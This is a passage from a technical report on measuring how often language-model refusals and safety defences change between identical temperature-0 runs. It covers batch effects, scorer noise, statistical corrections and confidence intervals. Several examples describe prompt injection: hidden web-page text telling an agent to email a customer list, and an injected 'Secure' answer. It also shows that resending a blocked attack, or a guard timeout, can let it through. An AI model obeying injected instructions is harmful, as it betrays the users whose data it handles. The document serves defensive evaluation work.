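A model that moves from a refusal to a vague answer full of warnings may not have given an attacker anything useful, but the three-label system counts this as a flip. Larsen tested how much this matters by merging partial compliance with each of the other two labels in turn. Across all 20 runs per model, with the four temperatures combined, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

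There is no such breakdown for temperature 0 alone. If the same proportions applied there, the average of 7.8% would fall to about 5.6% or 3.6%, depending on which way the partial answers went.

Flips were also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs shared a label. This analysis again combines all four temperatures.

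| Topic | Requests | Share unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 118 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0% |

The percentages need some caution because copyright, hacking and misinformation together account for about 132 unstable requests, more than the total reported for any single model. Some requests may have fallen under two topics, or the analysis may have combined responses from several models. Neither would easily explain the gap between copyright and the other topics.

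Larsen suggests that models receive clear training on self-harm but less clear training on whether reproducing a copyrighted text counts as harm. Requests with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than others, and requests of several sentences were slightly less stable, but both correlations were weak. This pattern fits the near-tie explanation, since a borderline request would give "Sure" and "Sorry" closer logits than an obviously harmful one would. However, Larsen did not record logits, so this link is an inference.

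A flip rate therefore depends on the set of prompts as well as the defence. The same model could look almost perfectly stable on self-harm requests and very unstable on copyright requests. Someone mainly worried about a model helping with cyberattacks would learn little from an average if a large share of the flips came from copyright requests.

### How a 5% flip rate fits with 98.7% agreement

Larsen also treated the majority label of the five runs as correct and measured how often a single run agreed with it. This analysis covered only Llama 3.1 8B and used a different scorer, the larger Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0. For the 8B model, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

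Larsen's agreement of 98.7% is consistent with a flip rate of about 5%, because a request that flips still gets its majority verdict on most runs. A single run always matches the majority on the 95% of requests that don't flip, and matches it about 70% of the time on the other 5%. It should therefore disagree with the majority on about 5% × 30%, or 1.5%, of all requests, which is close to the 1.3% that Larsen found.

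Larsen concludes from this result that one run per prompt is enough under greedy decoding. That is reasonable for comparing the overall refusal rates of two models, where an error of about 1% on individual prompts rarely matters. It is less suitable for judging a defence. If a model refuses a request in four runs out of five, the majority label is "refusal" and the one run that complied counts as a measurement error, even though an attacker would have succeeded in that run.

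### Changing the batch on purpose

Larsen kept the batch size fixed and let the software group the requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, deliberately changed the batch and checked whether the label changed with it. For example, the same prompt might run alone and then in a batch of eight, with greedy decoding both times. The work consists of four linked studies.

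The initial study tested three small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and scored 31,410 responses. Its safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that test for social bias. Ordinary questions about knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as controls, to show whether refusals change more readily than other answers. Under automated scoring, the label changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the control comparisons.

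A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour and the other 46 to be scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scoring program no longer recognised. Kadadekar estimates a corrected rate of about 0.16%. Only one person did the review, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have agreed about the 17. However, the correction is large enough that even a fairly different judgement would leave the rate well below the automated rate.

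The next study extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. With automated scoring and no hand review, the share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models. Overall, safety answers were no more likely to change than the controls, so the excess in the initial study did not generalise. A model's type of safety training did not detectably predict its rate. The best predictor was how often the model's text changed between batch conditions, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the share of changed safety labels. Text changes are much easier to count than changes in decisions because they need no scorer, so a developer could use them to find the models that need closer testing.

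Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect across five mixes of neighbouring requests, with 14,250 records in total. However, the study could only have detected a difference of about 4.7 percentage points or more, which is far above the rates in the other studies. It also confirmed in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together.

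The changes did not go in a consistent direction. In the study of neighbouring requests, 28 of 31 changes went towards the unsafe answer, but across the 15 models, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. On this evidence, batching makes decisions less repeatable but doesn't generally make models less safe.

In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had apparently changed in the initial study. The prompts ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU with vLLM, once with standard kernels and once with batch-invariant ones. With the standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, but none changed with the batch-invariant kernels. The same intervention made all 1,000 completions about Richard Feynman identical, and here it was applied to decisions about harmful requests. The result is strong evidence that these flips came from the order of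 summation.

Kadadekar had selected prompts that had already appeared to flip, so the 22 out of 55 is not a flip rate. The other 33 did not flip again, which suggests that a list of unstable prompts from one test may be only partly valid in another, even with the same models.

### An independent repeat with disguised requests

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide another measurement in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They studied how models respond to requests written in disguised characters, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. To check their results, they repeated some of the tests with the same models, prompts and greedy decoding. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the batch size was eight.

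Between 12% and 58% of the responses were byte-identical in the repeat, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judged only whether each response was a refusal. It was also instructed to count irrelevant answers and mere repetitions of the request as refusals, so some of the changes may not be between declining and helping. Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation to batch composition, which fits the other evidence, but they did not test this with batch-invariant kernels.

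The changes in verdict largely cancelled out, so a tester who compared only the totals would have thought the defence was stable. In the nine sets of 100 harmful prompts with a reported repeat, the overall refusal rate changed by at most two percentage points, and in five of them it did not change.

### Why the results differ so much

Larsen's rates at temperature 0 are between 30 and 75 times as high as Kadadekar's corrected rate. The table compares the three tests.

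| | Larsen | Zhang and colleagues | Kadadekar, initial study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 4.9% to 12.0% | 1.0% to 4.3% | about 0.16% |
| Runs compared | five repeats | two repeats | pairs of batch conditions |
| Labels | refusal, partial, compliance | refusal or not | mainly refusal or compliance |
| Scorer | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5 mini | a program, then one human reviewer |
| Prompts | plain harmful requests | disguised requests | harmful, jailbreak and bias prompts |
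| Model size | 7 to 12 billion | 7 to 8 billion | 1 to 3 billion |
| Unit counted | prompts | verdicts | comparisons |

About half of Larsen's flip rate comes from running each request five times instead of twice. Two runs picked at random differ 40% of the time if the five runs split four to one, and 60% of the time if they split three to two. The two kinds of split seem to be about equally common in this test, so with only two runs per request the flip rates would have been roughly 2.4% to 5.7%, assuming that few requests received all three labels. This range overlaps with the one from Zhang and colleagues.

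The labels account for another part of the difference. Merging partial compliance with one of the other labels reduced Larsen's combined flip rate by 29% to 54%. Applying the same reduction to the two-run rates gives about 1.1% to 4.1%, which overlaps with the 0.00% to 2.39% that Kadadekar found for 15 models before any hand review. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that the model behaviour observed in the two projects differs much less than the headline figures.

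Much of what remains comes from the scoring. Kadadekar's reviewer rejected 73% of the candidates, while nobody checked Larsen's flips by hand. Taking 73% off Larsen's figures would be wrong, because Larsen's language model should be better than Kadadekar's simple program at recognising a reworded refusal. But the language model also makes errors, since it gave different labels to identical responses in nine sets.

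The unit of counting matters because Kadadekar compared each prompt under several conditions. If a prompt runs alone and then in five batch sizes, and its label changes in only one of them, counting by comparison gives one change in five. Larsen's rule would count the prompt as flipped. Both rules are valid, but counting by prompt gives a higher rate when a prompt's label changes in some comparisons and not others.

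The remaining differences are harder to quantify. About 13% of Larsen's requests concern copyright, by far the least stable topic, whereas none of Kadadekar's three groups of safety prompts is specifically about copyright. The models also differ, and Kadadekar's results for 15 models show how much the choice of model can matter even when the method stays the same. The corrected rate of 0.16% comes from only three models, all very small.

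For models of up to 12 billion parameters, two greedy runs on the same harmful request probably produce different decisions between 0.1% and a few percent of the time. The 12% figure is correct for five runs and three labels, but it would be misleading as the chance that resending a request once changes the decision. The 0.16% figure is equally misleading as a general rate for trained refusal, because it is based on 17 cases and one reviewer.

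### Guard models and prompted judges

All three projects measured trained refusal. Guard models produce much shorter outputs, so they have fewer chances to diverge, but a guard that outputs a number can still give a different one from run to run.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that writes no text and returns a probability for each possible answer to a question set by the developer. In a chemistry task, Jev judged whether answers met the criteria for a grade, and the paper reports five passes over the same items. The probabilities were identical in all five passes for only 4% to 36% of the items, depending on how the question was asked. But only about 3% of the items ever changed verdict, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

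The 3% figure comes from grading chemistry answers, which is not a security task, so it does not apply to attacks. Changed verdicts should still be concentrated around the threshold, because a small shift in a score changes the verdict only when the score is close to the threshold. A guard model that reports a score therefore has a practical advantage over trained refusal, since developers can see which decisions were close.

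*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often decisions changed when identical inputs were sent again. Five prompted judges, including GPT-6 Astra, changed 1.5% to 8.6% of their decisions, while Jev changed at most 1% and the guard model Llama Guard 3 changed none. The paper does not state the judges' temperature, so these figures cannot be taken as temperature-0 rates.

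Repeating a test does not automatically produce a flip rate. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guard models and prompted judges from 17 developers, and repeated its content-moderation tests five times to put a 95% interval around each system's overall detection rate. That interval is useful for choosing between systems, but the results from Zhang and colleagues show that the overall rate can stay stable while the verdicts on many individual inputs change. Five repeats per input would also be enough to calculate a flip rate if testers published the verdict from each run.

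### What is missing for large commercial models

Larsen tested nothing above 12 billion parameters and warns that larger or closed models may behave differently. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, comes closest to measuring this. Broadwater planned 100 runs at temperature 0 for each of about 225 prompts, on GPT-4o and three smaller models with downloadable weights. Broadwater reports that models alternated between refusing and complying on some prompts under the same settings, but does not give the number of such prompts, either overall or for each model. The paper therefore provides no flip rate for GPT-4o.

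Broadwater reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0 from a preliminary test on the small model Gemma 3N. This is the share of runs with a bad outcome, so it does not show whether the same prompts failed every time. Broadwater also describes failure probabilities as rising with the number of repeats. More repeats will reveal more prompts that fail at least once, but they should not raise the expected share of runs that fail.

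One relevant figure for a more recent commercial model comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score other models' answers three times at temperature 0. The score was identical in all three runs for 94% of the items. The scores were numerical, so even a small change counted as a difference. If an application had turned them into a decision to block or pass, many of the changes would not have affected the decision.

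In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer in at least nine runs on 98% of the questions, compared with 79% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They did not test temperature 0, so most of this variation presumably came from random sampling, and the results don't show whether larger models are more stable at temperature 0. They also limited most responses to three tokens, which leaves little room for the text to diverge.

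Atil and colleagues found less encouraging results at temperature 0 with longer responses. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Llama 3 8B on five of the eight tasks but less consistent on the other three. On professional accounting questions, all ten runs of the larger model agreed on 69.5% of the answers, compared with 89.0% for the smaller one. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how consistent a large model will be at temperature 0, particularly when it writes a long reply.

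None of these works reports a per-input flip rate for a large commercial model's refusals at temperature 0. Outsiders can no longer measure this rate for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which do not accept a temperature setting. A provider could still separate sampling from numerical variation by rerunning the same requests on its own servers, first with greedy decoding alone and then with both greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels.

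## Could the change come from the scoring rather than the defence?

A recorded flip means that the same message was labelled "block" in one run and "failure" in another. The defence may have behaved differently, or the scorer may have labelled the same behaviour differently. A tester who keeps only the labels can't tell which. This is mainly a problem for trained refusal, where the scorer has to interpret a whole reply.

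Suppose a defence's behaviour differs between two runs with probability *d*, and the scorer is right about one run and wrong about the other with probability *s*. If there are only two labels and these events are independent, the recorded verdict changes with probability

$$d(1-s) + (1-d)s$$

If *d* is 0.2% and *s* is 1%, the tester records a change in about 1.2% of pairs, six times the defence's real rate. The scorer causes about five in six of those changes.

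### Scoring the same output again

A tester can tell whether a changed label comes from the scorer or from the reply by saving every output and scoring each one several times. Suppose the tester sends a message five times, saves the five replies and runs the scorer five times on each. If a single reply gets different labels, the scorer is noisy, because nothing else changed. If each reply always gets the same label but the labels differ between replies, the difference comes from the text. Larsen's check did this only for requests whose five replies happened to be identical, but saving the outputs makes it possible for every reply.

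Rescoring doesn't catch every scoring error, because a repeatable scorer can still change its label in response to a harmless change of wording. Kadadekar's reviewer found this kind of error among the apparent flips. Someone therefore has to read the pairs of replies that received different labels and decide whether the behaviour really changed.

### How repeatable are model scorers?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, to compare pairs of answers to 29 questions on subjects from coding to ethics. For each pair, the model chose the better answer or called a tie. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0.

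Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the average share of trials that disagreed with the most common verdict. It fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0 for GPT-4o mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The definition used for defences counts an input as flipped if it ever receives more than one verdict. By that definition, GPT-4.1 mini's rate at temperature 0 would be 24% rather than 7.9%, because it gave mixed verdicts on seven of the 29 questions.

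Yagubyan suggests that batching and floating-point arithmetic cause the variation that remains at temperature 0. The study can't confirm this because it also randomised the order of the two answers. A judge that always preferred the first answer would split its verdicts roughly evenly, even on a deterministic server. The study shows that setting a scorer to temperature 0 helps but may not be enough. Its percentages don't apply to security tests, because the answers were deliberately close in quality and none of the comparisons was about whether a defence had failed.

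Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave models a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, and asked whether the agent's behaviour was safe. They sent each prompt three times at temperature 0 and counted how many pairs of verdicts on the same prompt disagreed.

| Judge | Agent records | Pairs that disagreed |
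|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 500 | 6.8% |

This range overlaps with the rates at which small models' refusals appear to change between two greedy runs. If GPT-5.4 mini were this noisy when scoring a defence that never changed its behaviour, the defence would seem to flip in nearly 7% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge in the group, was only slightly more consistent.

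But these rates are probably too high for ordinary refusals. For one of the two benchmarks, Weng and colleagues chose half their records from cases where the human label depended on how strictly people read the rules. Such cases make up only about 10% of that benchmark. A plain "I can't help with that" should be easier to score consistently.

Weng and colleagues used these reruns as a baseline for their main experiment, in which they reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Each kind of rewording changed about 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts, but 6.8% changed with no rewording, so rewording added an average of only 1.1 percentage points. Without the baseline, GPT-5.4 mini would have looked like the judge most sensitive to wording, though it was the least sensitive of the four small ones.

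The same subtraction works for a defence. If a tester records changes in 1.2% of pairs, and the scorer labels 1% of saved outputs differently when it scores them again, the tester can attribute the changes in about 0.2% of pairs to real differences between the replies. Scoring each output several times and taking the majority label reduces the noise. In Yagubyan's experiment at temperature 1, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases, and a majority of 11 matched it in 95%.

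### From the observed rate to the true rate

Repeating the scoring doesn't help if the scorer makes the same mistake every time. Sensitivity and specificity describe the scorer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it labels as failures, and specificity is the share of real blocks it labels as blocks. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for the share of answers that a model marks as correct. For failures of a defence it becomes

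$$q = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

where *θ* is the true failure rate and *q* is the rate that the scorer reports on average. The first term counts the real failures that the scorer catches, and the second counts the false alarms.

Suppose a defence fails in 0.1% of runs, and the scorer catches every failure but also wrongly counts 1% of blocks as failures. In 10,000 runs, the tester would expect roughly these results.

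| | Scored as failure | Scored as block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Real blocks | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 110 | 9,890 | 10,000 |

The tester reports a failure rate of 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate, and about 91% of the recorded failures are false alarms. The scorer is right 99% of the time, but there are 999 blocks for every real failure, so a 1% error rate on blocks produces about ten false alarms for each real failure.

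Solving the formula for *θ* gives a correction, usually called the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\theta = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In this example, the correction gives (1.1% − 1%) / 99%, or about 0.1%, which is the right answer. However, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. An estimate of 0.8% would give a corrected failure rate of 0.3%, and an estimate of 1.2% an impossible rate of −0.1%.

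Testers estimate the two accuracy figures from outputs that people have labelled by hand. Lee and colleagues show how uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_b} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_f}}$$

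where *n* is the number of scored runs, and *m<sub>b</sub>* and *m<sub>f</sub>* are the numbers of hand-labelled blocks and failures. With 10,000 runs and 1,000 hand-labelled blocks, the standard error in the example is about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the true rate. Most of it comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about false alarms, so scoring more runs would barely help.

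Calibration sets are often much smaller than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked three of the 94 other pairs as similar. That is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 9%. This uncertainty may be acceptable when measuring something common, but it is too large for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%.

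When failures are rare, it is better to have a person read every output the scorer flags. In the example, this takes 110 readings and finds all ten real failures. Even ignoring the scorer and reading 1,000 random outputs would give a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, smaller than the correction's. Lee and colleagues likewise find that correcting a model's scores has the largest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%.

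Reading the flagged outputs doesn't reveal the failures that the scorer missed. Suppose a scorer never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of real failures, and a test records no failures. The correction divides zero by 0.7 and returns zero, but real failures may still have occurred. If the misses are independent, the chance that every real failure goes unrecorded is 30% for one failure, 9% for two, and 2.7% for three.

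The zero is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with a perfect scorer. Any upper bound on the failure rate that a tester derives from it has to be divided by 0.7, which raises the bound by 43%. Even the raised bound may be too low, because the scorer's misses are often not independent. A scorer that misses harmful instructions written as a poem may miss them every time the tester repeats the message.

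Some scorers have done much worse than this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several older scorers with human labels on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them successful attacks. One scorer missed 74% of the successes, and another wrongly marked 23% of the other responses as successes.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator in the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that labels at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that correcting a failure rate therefore requires a scorer that flags real failures more often than it flags blocks. The correction becomes unreliable well before J reaches 0, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. A scorer that is right 55% of the time on an even mix of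 failures and blocks has a J of 0.1, so the correction multiplies those errors by ten.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that scorers can come close to this in practice. Its researchers ran five attacks on four models with downloadable weights and used one automatic scorer to select outputs that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these outputs and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. Four other scorers did little better than chance on an even mix of harmful and harmless outputs from this collection.

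The selection makes the result worse than it would be in an ordinary test. One scorer had already judged every output in the collection harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the easy refusals that make up most of a normal test were missing. Nobody labelled the outputs that this scorer judged harmless, so the collection can't show how many harmful outputs it missed. The near-chance accuracy is best understood as a result for difficult cases, which are also the most likely to produce recorded flips.

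The same work shows how retries make false alarms accumulate. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and succeeds if the scorer flags any reply. If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently in each run, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. False alarms also affect tests that repeat a message to look for flips. With five repeats at the same rate, about 5% of the messages that the defence always blocks would appear to get through at least once.

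Even a good scorer can give misleading results when its error rates differ between the calibration set and the test. Lee and colleagues allow the share of real failures to differ, but they assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption is risky when a tester calibrates a scorer on one defence and uses it to compare several.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to biology questions. The scorer, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of accuracy figures gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

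The same thing could happen with defences. Suppose defence A fails in 2% of runs and otherwise refuses in one short sentence, while defence B fails in 1% and explains its refusals at length. The scorer catches 90% of failures for both, but long refusals often mention the dangerous subject, so the scorer's false-alarm rate is 1% for A and 3% for B.

| | True rate | Observed rate | Corrected with A's accuracy figures | Corrected with each defence's own figures |
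|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Defence B | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

The shared correction leaves B looking worse than A, although B is twice as good. A tester therefore needs hand-labelled outputs from each defence, and preferably from each kind of attack.

### Errors that look like blocks

Some runs produce no verdict, which can happen when the request times out, the provider rejects it because its servers are full, or the reply reaches the length limit before it gets to anything harmful. A test script that looks only for harmful text will count all of these as blocks. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, a 400-run study, Erdem (2026) initially counted 91 capacity errors from Anthropic's service as safety refusals because the logging code gave both the same label.

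These errors can also create false flips. If an attack gets through once and the next request times out, the log shows a failure followed by a block. A timeout can also let an attack through, because some applications accept a message when their guard model doesn't respond in time. An attacker can exploit that, so it is a real failure of the deployed system, even though the guard model never produced a decision.

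Leaving out the runs with errors can also skew the results. Capacity errors are most common when a server is busy, so dropping those runs removes some of the cases where batches differ most from those on a quiet server. Testers can retry the failed requests but should keep a record of the original errors.

Calculating the result under different assumptions shows how much the errors matter. If 1,000 runs include 20 failures and 100 errors, the failure rate is 2.0% with the errors counted as blocks, 2.2% with them left out, and 12% with them counted as failures. Weng and colleagues did something similar for Gemini 3 Flash, which often returned verdicts that their program couldn't read. Rewording the policy changed 7.6% of its verdicts, over and above the baseline, when they left out the unreadable ones, and 26.6% when they counted each one as a change.

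### Model scorers and programmatic checks

A program can score some attacks without interpreting any text. Suppose an attacker hides text in a web page telling an AI agent to email a customer list to an outside address. The tester can search the log for an email the agent sent to that address. The same log always gives the same result, so any change in the result comes from the agent or its surroundings, not the scorer.

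The program detects only what its rule describes. It would miss an agent that posted the list on a public website or pasted it into a shared document. A broader rule that flags every email would catch more attacks, but it would also wrongly flag emails the user had asked the agent to send. The rule also has to distinguish attempted actions from completed ones, because a guard may have blocked an email the agent tried to send.

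An agent that does nothing will also pass this kind of check. If a defence makes the agent stop using its tools, the log will contain no forbidden calls, and the defence will look perfect. The tester can detect this by running the same tasks without the attack and checking that the agent still completes them.

Programs are less suitable when the harm is in the text itself. A search for phrases such as "I cannot help" misses refusals worded differently, and it can count a reply as a block even if the reply apologises and then gives full instructions. A model scorer can handle both cases because it scores the meaning of the whole reply. However, it may give different labels to the same text, and its labels can depend on details of its instructions. When Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a policy to the front without changing their meaning, 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts changed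 beyond the baseline.

Adding more model scorers doesn't necessarily solve this, because a vote removes only the errors that differ between scorers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that for several kinds of harmful request, the scorers agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong according to the human labels.

Tests of agents can use both a program to check the actions and a model to check the text. A person can then read the runs that either method scored as a failure, along with a random sample of those that both scored as blocks. Without that sample, the tester cannot estimate how many failures both methods missed.

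## What can be learned when an attack is blocked in one run and passes in another?

In April 2024 the security company NCC Group published an early demonstration that a blocked attack can pass when it is resent unchanged. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, Selvi (2024) tried a prompt injection, an attack that places new instructions inside text that a model has to process. The injected text told an application to always answer "Secure". The application first answered "Insecure", so the attack appeared to have failed, but it answered "Secure" when Selvi repeated the same input.

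Selvi compares this with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query. A database responds to the same query in the same way, so a tester can learn far more from one attempt on a database than from one on a language model. Selvi doesn't give the temperature and attributes the change to the sampling settings, so the demonstration is not evidence about temperature 0. But the statistical problem is much the same whatever causes the variation.

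### One block and one failure

A single failure, once someone has checked the scoring, proves that the defence can fail on that input, even if it blocks the same input in later runs. If a developer has promised that the defence always stops that input, the promise is false.

If a defence blocks an attack in one run and misses it in another, its failure probability on that input is above 0 and below 1, but the two runs give almost no information about where in that range it lies. An attack that gets through half the time will produce one block and one miss in 50% of pairs of runs. An attack that gets through once in fifty runs will still produce that result in about 4% of pairs.

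The tester's reason for stopping also matters. Suppose a tester resends a message until it gets through, then reports one failure in however many runs it took. If the true probability of failure is 10% per run, the reported rates will average about 26%, because a failure on the first or second run produces a rate of 100% or 50%. A failure found this way therefore proves that the defence can fail, but gives a poor estimate of how often it does.

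### Intervals for a handful of runs

A confidence interval gives the range of failure probabilities that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. For one failure in two runs, its lower end is the probability *p* at which at least one failure would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$1-(1-p)^2 = 0.025$$

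This gives 1.3%. The upper end is 98.7% by symmetry, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure probability was before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the updated distribution after *f* failures and *b* blocks is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *f* and 1 + *b*. After one failure and one block, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 9% to 91%.

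| Failures | Normal approximation | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | −19% to 119% | 1% to 99% | 9% to 91% |
| 2 of 5 | −3% to 83% | 5% to 85% | 12% to 78% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 19% to 81% | 23% to 77% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |

The normal approximation takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives impossible values in the top two rows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a better approximation that gives about 9% to 91% for one failure in two runs. They consider the exact interval safe but usually wider than necessary.

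The Bayesian interval is narrower partly because the prior adds information. A uniform prior treats a failure rate above 90% as being as plausible as one below 10%, which few people would believe of a working defence. A prior with an average of 10% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9) would give an interval of 2% to 41% from the same two runs. The result depends this much on the prior because two runs provide very little information.

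### Comparing two defences

Suppose an attack gets past defence A in none of five runs and past defence B in two of five. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if the defences are equally good. There are 45 ways to choose the two runs out of ten in which the attack succeeds. Both runs belong to B in ten of these and to A in another ten, so the two-sided p-value is 20/45, or 0.44, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

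If A had no failures, B would have to fail in at least four of its five runs to reach the threshold. If A's true failure rate were 0% and B's were 40%, only about 9% of such tests would reach it. With 15 runs each, 0 failures against 6 matches those rates and gives a p-value of 0.017. A high p-value in a small test doesn't show that two defences are equally good, and *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) includes the same caution about its own comparisons of clinical AI agents.

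When defences A and B face the same prompts, a tester can compare them prompt by prompt. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which their verdicts differ. If the defences are equally good, each of those prompts is as likely to be a failure for A alone as for B alone.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this approach to tell real changes in a model from numerical noise. They reran Llama 3.1 8B unchanged on 25,282 benchmark questions, and 331 scores changed. Of these, 163 went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, a nearly even split, as expected from noise. When they stored the model's KV cache in a less precise 8-bit format, 1,241 answers became wrong and 1,042 became right. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, but the one-sided p-value was about 0.00002.

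Repeated runs can make this test badly misleading. Suppose defences A and B differ on five of 100 prompts. B alone fails on four of them, and A alone fails on the fifth, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.375. The tester then runs every prompt ten times at temperature 0 and gets the same verdicts each time. Counting each run separately changes the split from 4 against 1 to 40 against 10 and lowers the p-value to about 0.00002, although the repeats add no evidence about which defence is better on other attacks. Kübler and colleagues use a limiting case like this to argue for averaging the repeats on each prompt before comparing the systems.

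*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes how counting repeated runs as independent produced a misleading result in a test of AI code review. The test had eight cases with three repeats each, and treating them as 24 independent runs gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.019 for two comparisons. But the repeats added almost no independent information, and the results were no longer significant when the analysis treated each case as one unit. Even without that change, correcting for all four comparisons in the test would have raised both p-values to 0.068.

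### What probability means when nothing is drawn at random

With no random draw at temperature 0, a message's chance of getting through comes from the serving conditions, such as the batch size and the type of GPU. Let *c* stand for one set of conditions, and let *f*(*x*, *c*) be 1 if the defence fails on input *x* under those conditions and 0 if it blocks. The per-input failure probability is

$$p(x) = \sum_c P(c)\, f(x,c)$$

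where *P*(*c*) is how often the conditions occur. The probability therefore belongs to the defence and its deployment together. If traffic doubles, *p*(*x*) can change even though the model and the message haven't.

Suppose a message gets through only when the server is quiet, which is the case for 30% of requests. A tester who sends it 20 times in a minute at night may see it get through every time. The exact confidence interval for its success rate would then be 83% to 100%, which excludes the true rate of 30%. The formula assumes 20 independent trials, but the runs all shared the same server conditions, so they amount to about one trial.

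Some evidence suggests that the performance of commercial services varies with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for nearly three months. Daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variation in the average scores. They used a single problem at a temperature of 1 and could only suggest server load as the cause, so the figure doesn't carry over to verdicts at temperature 0. The study does show that runs sent together can be affected by something that doesn't affect runs sent at another hour.

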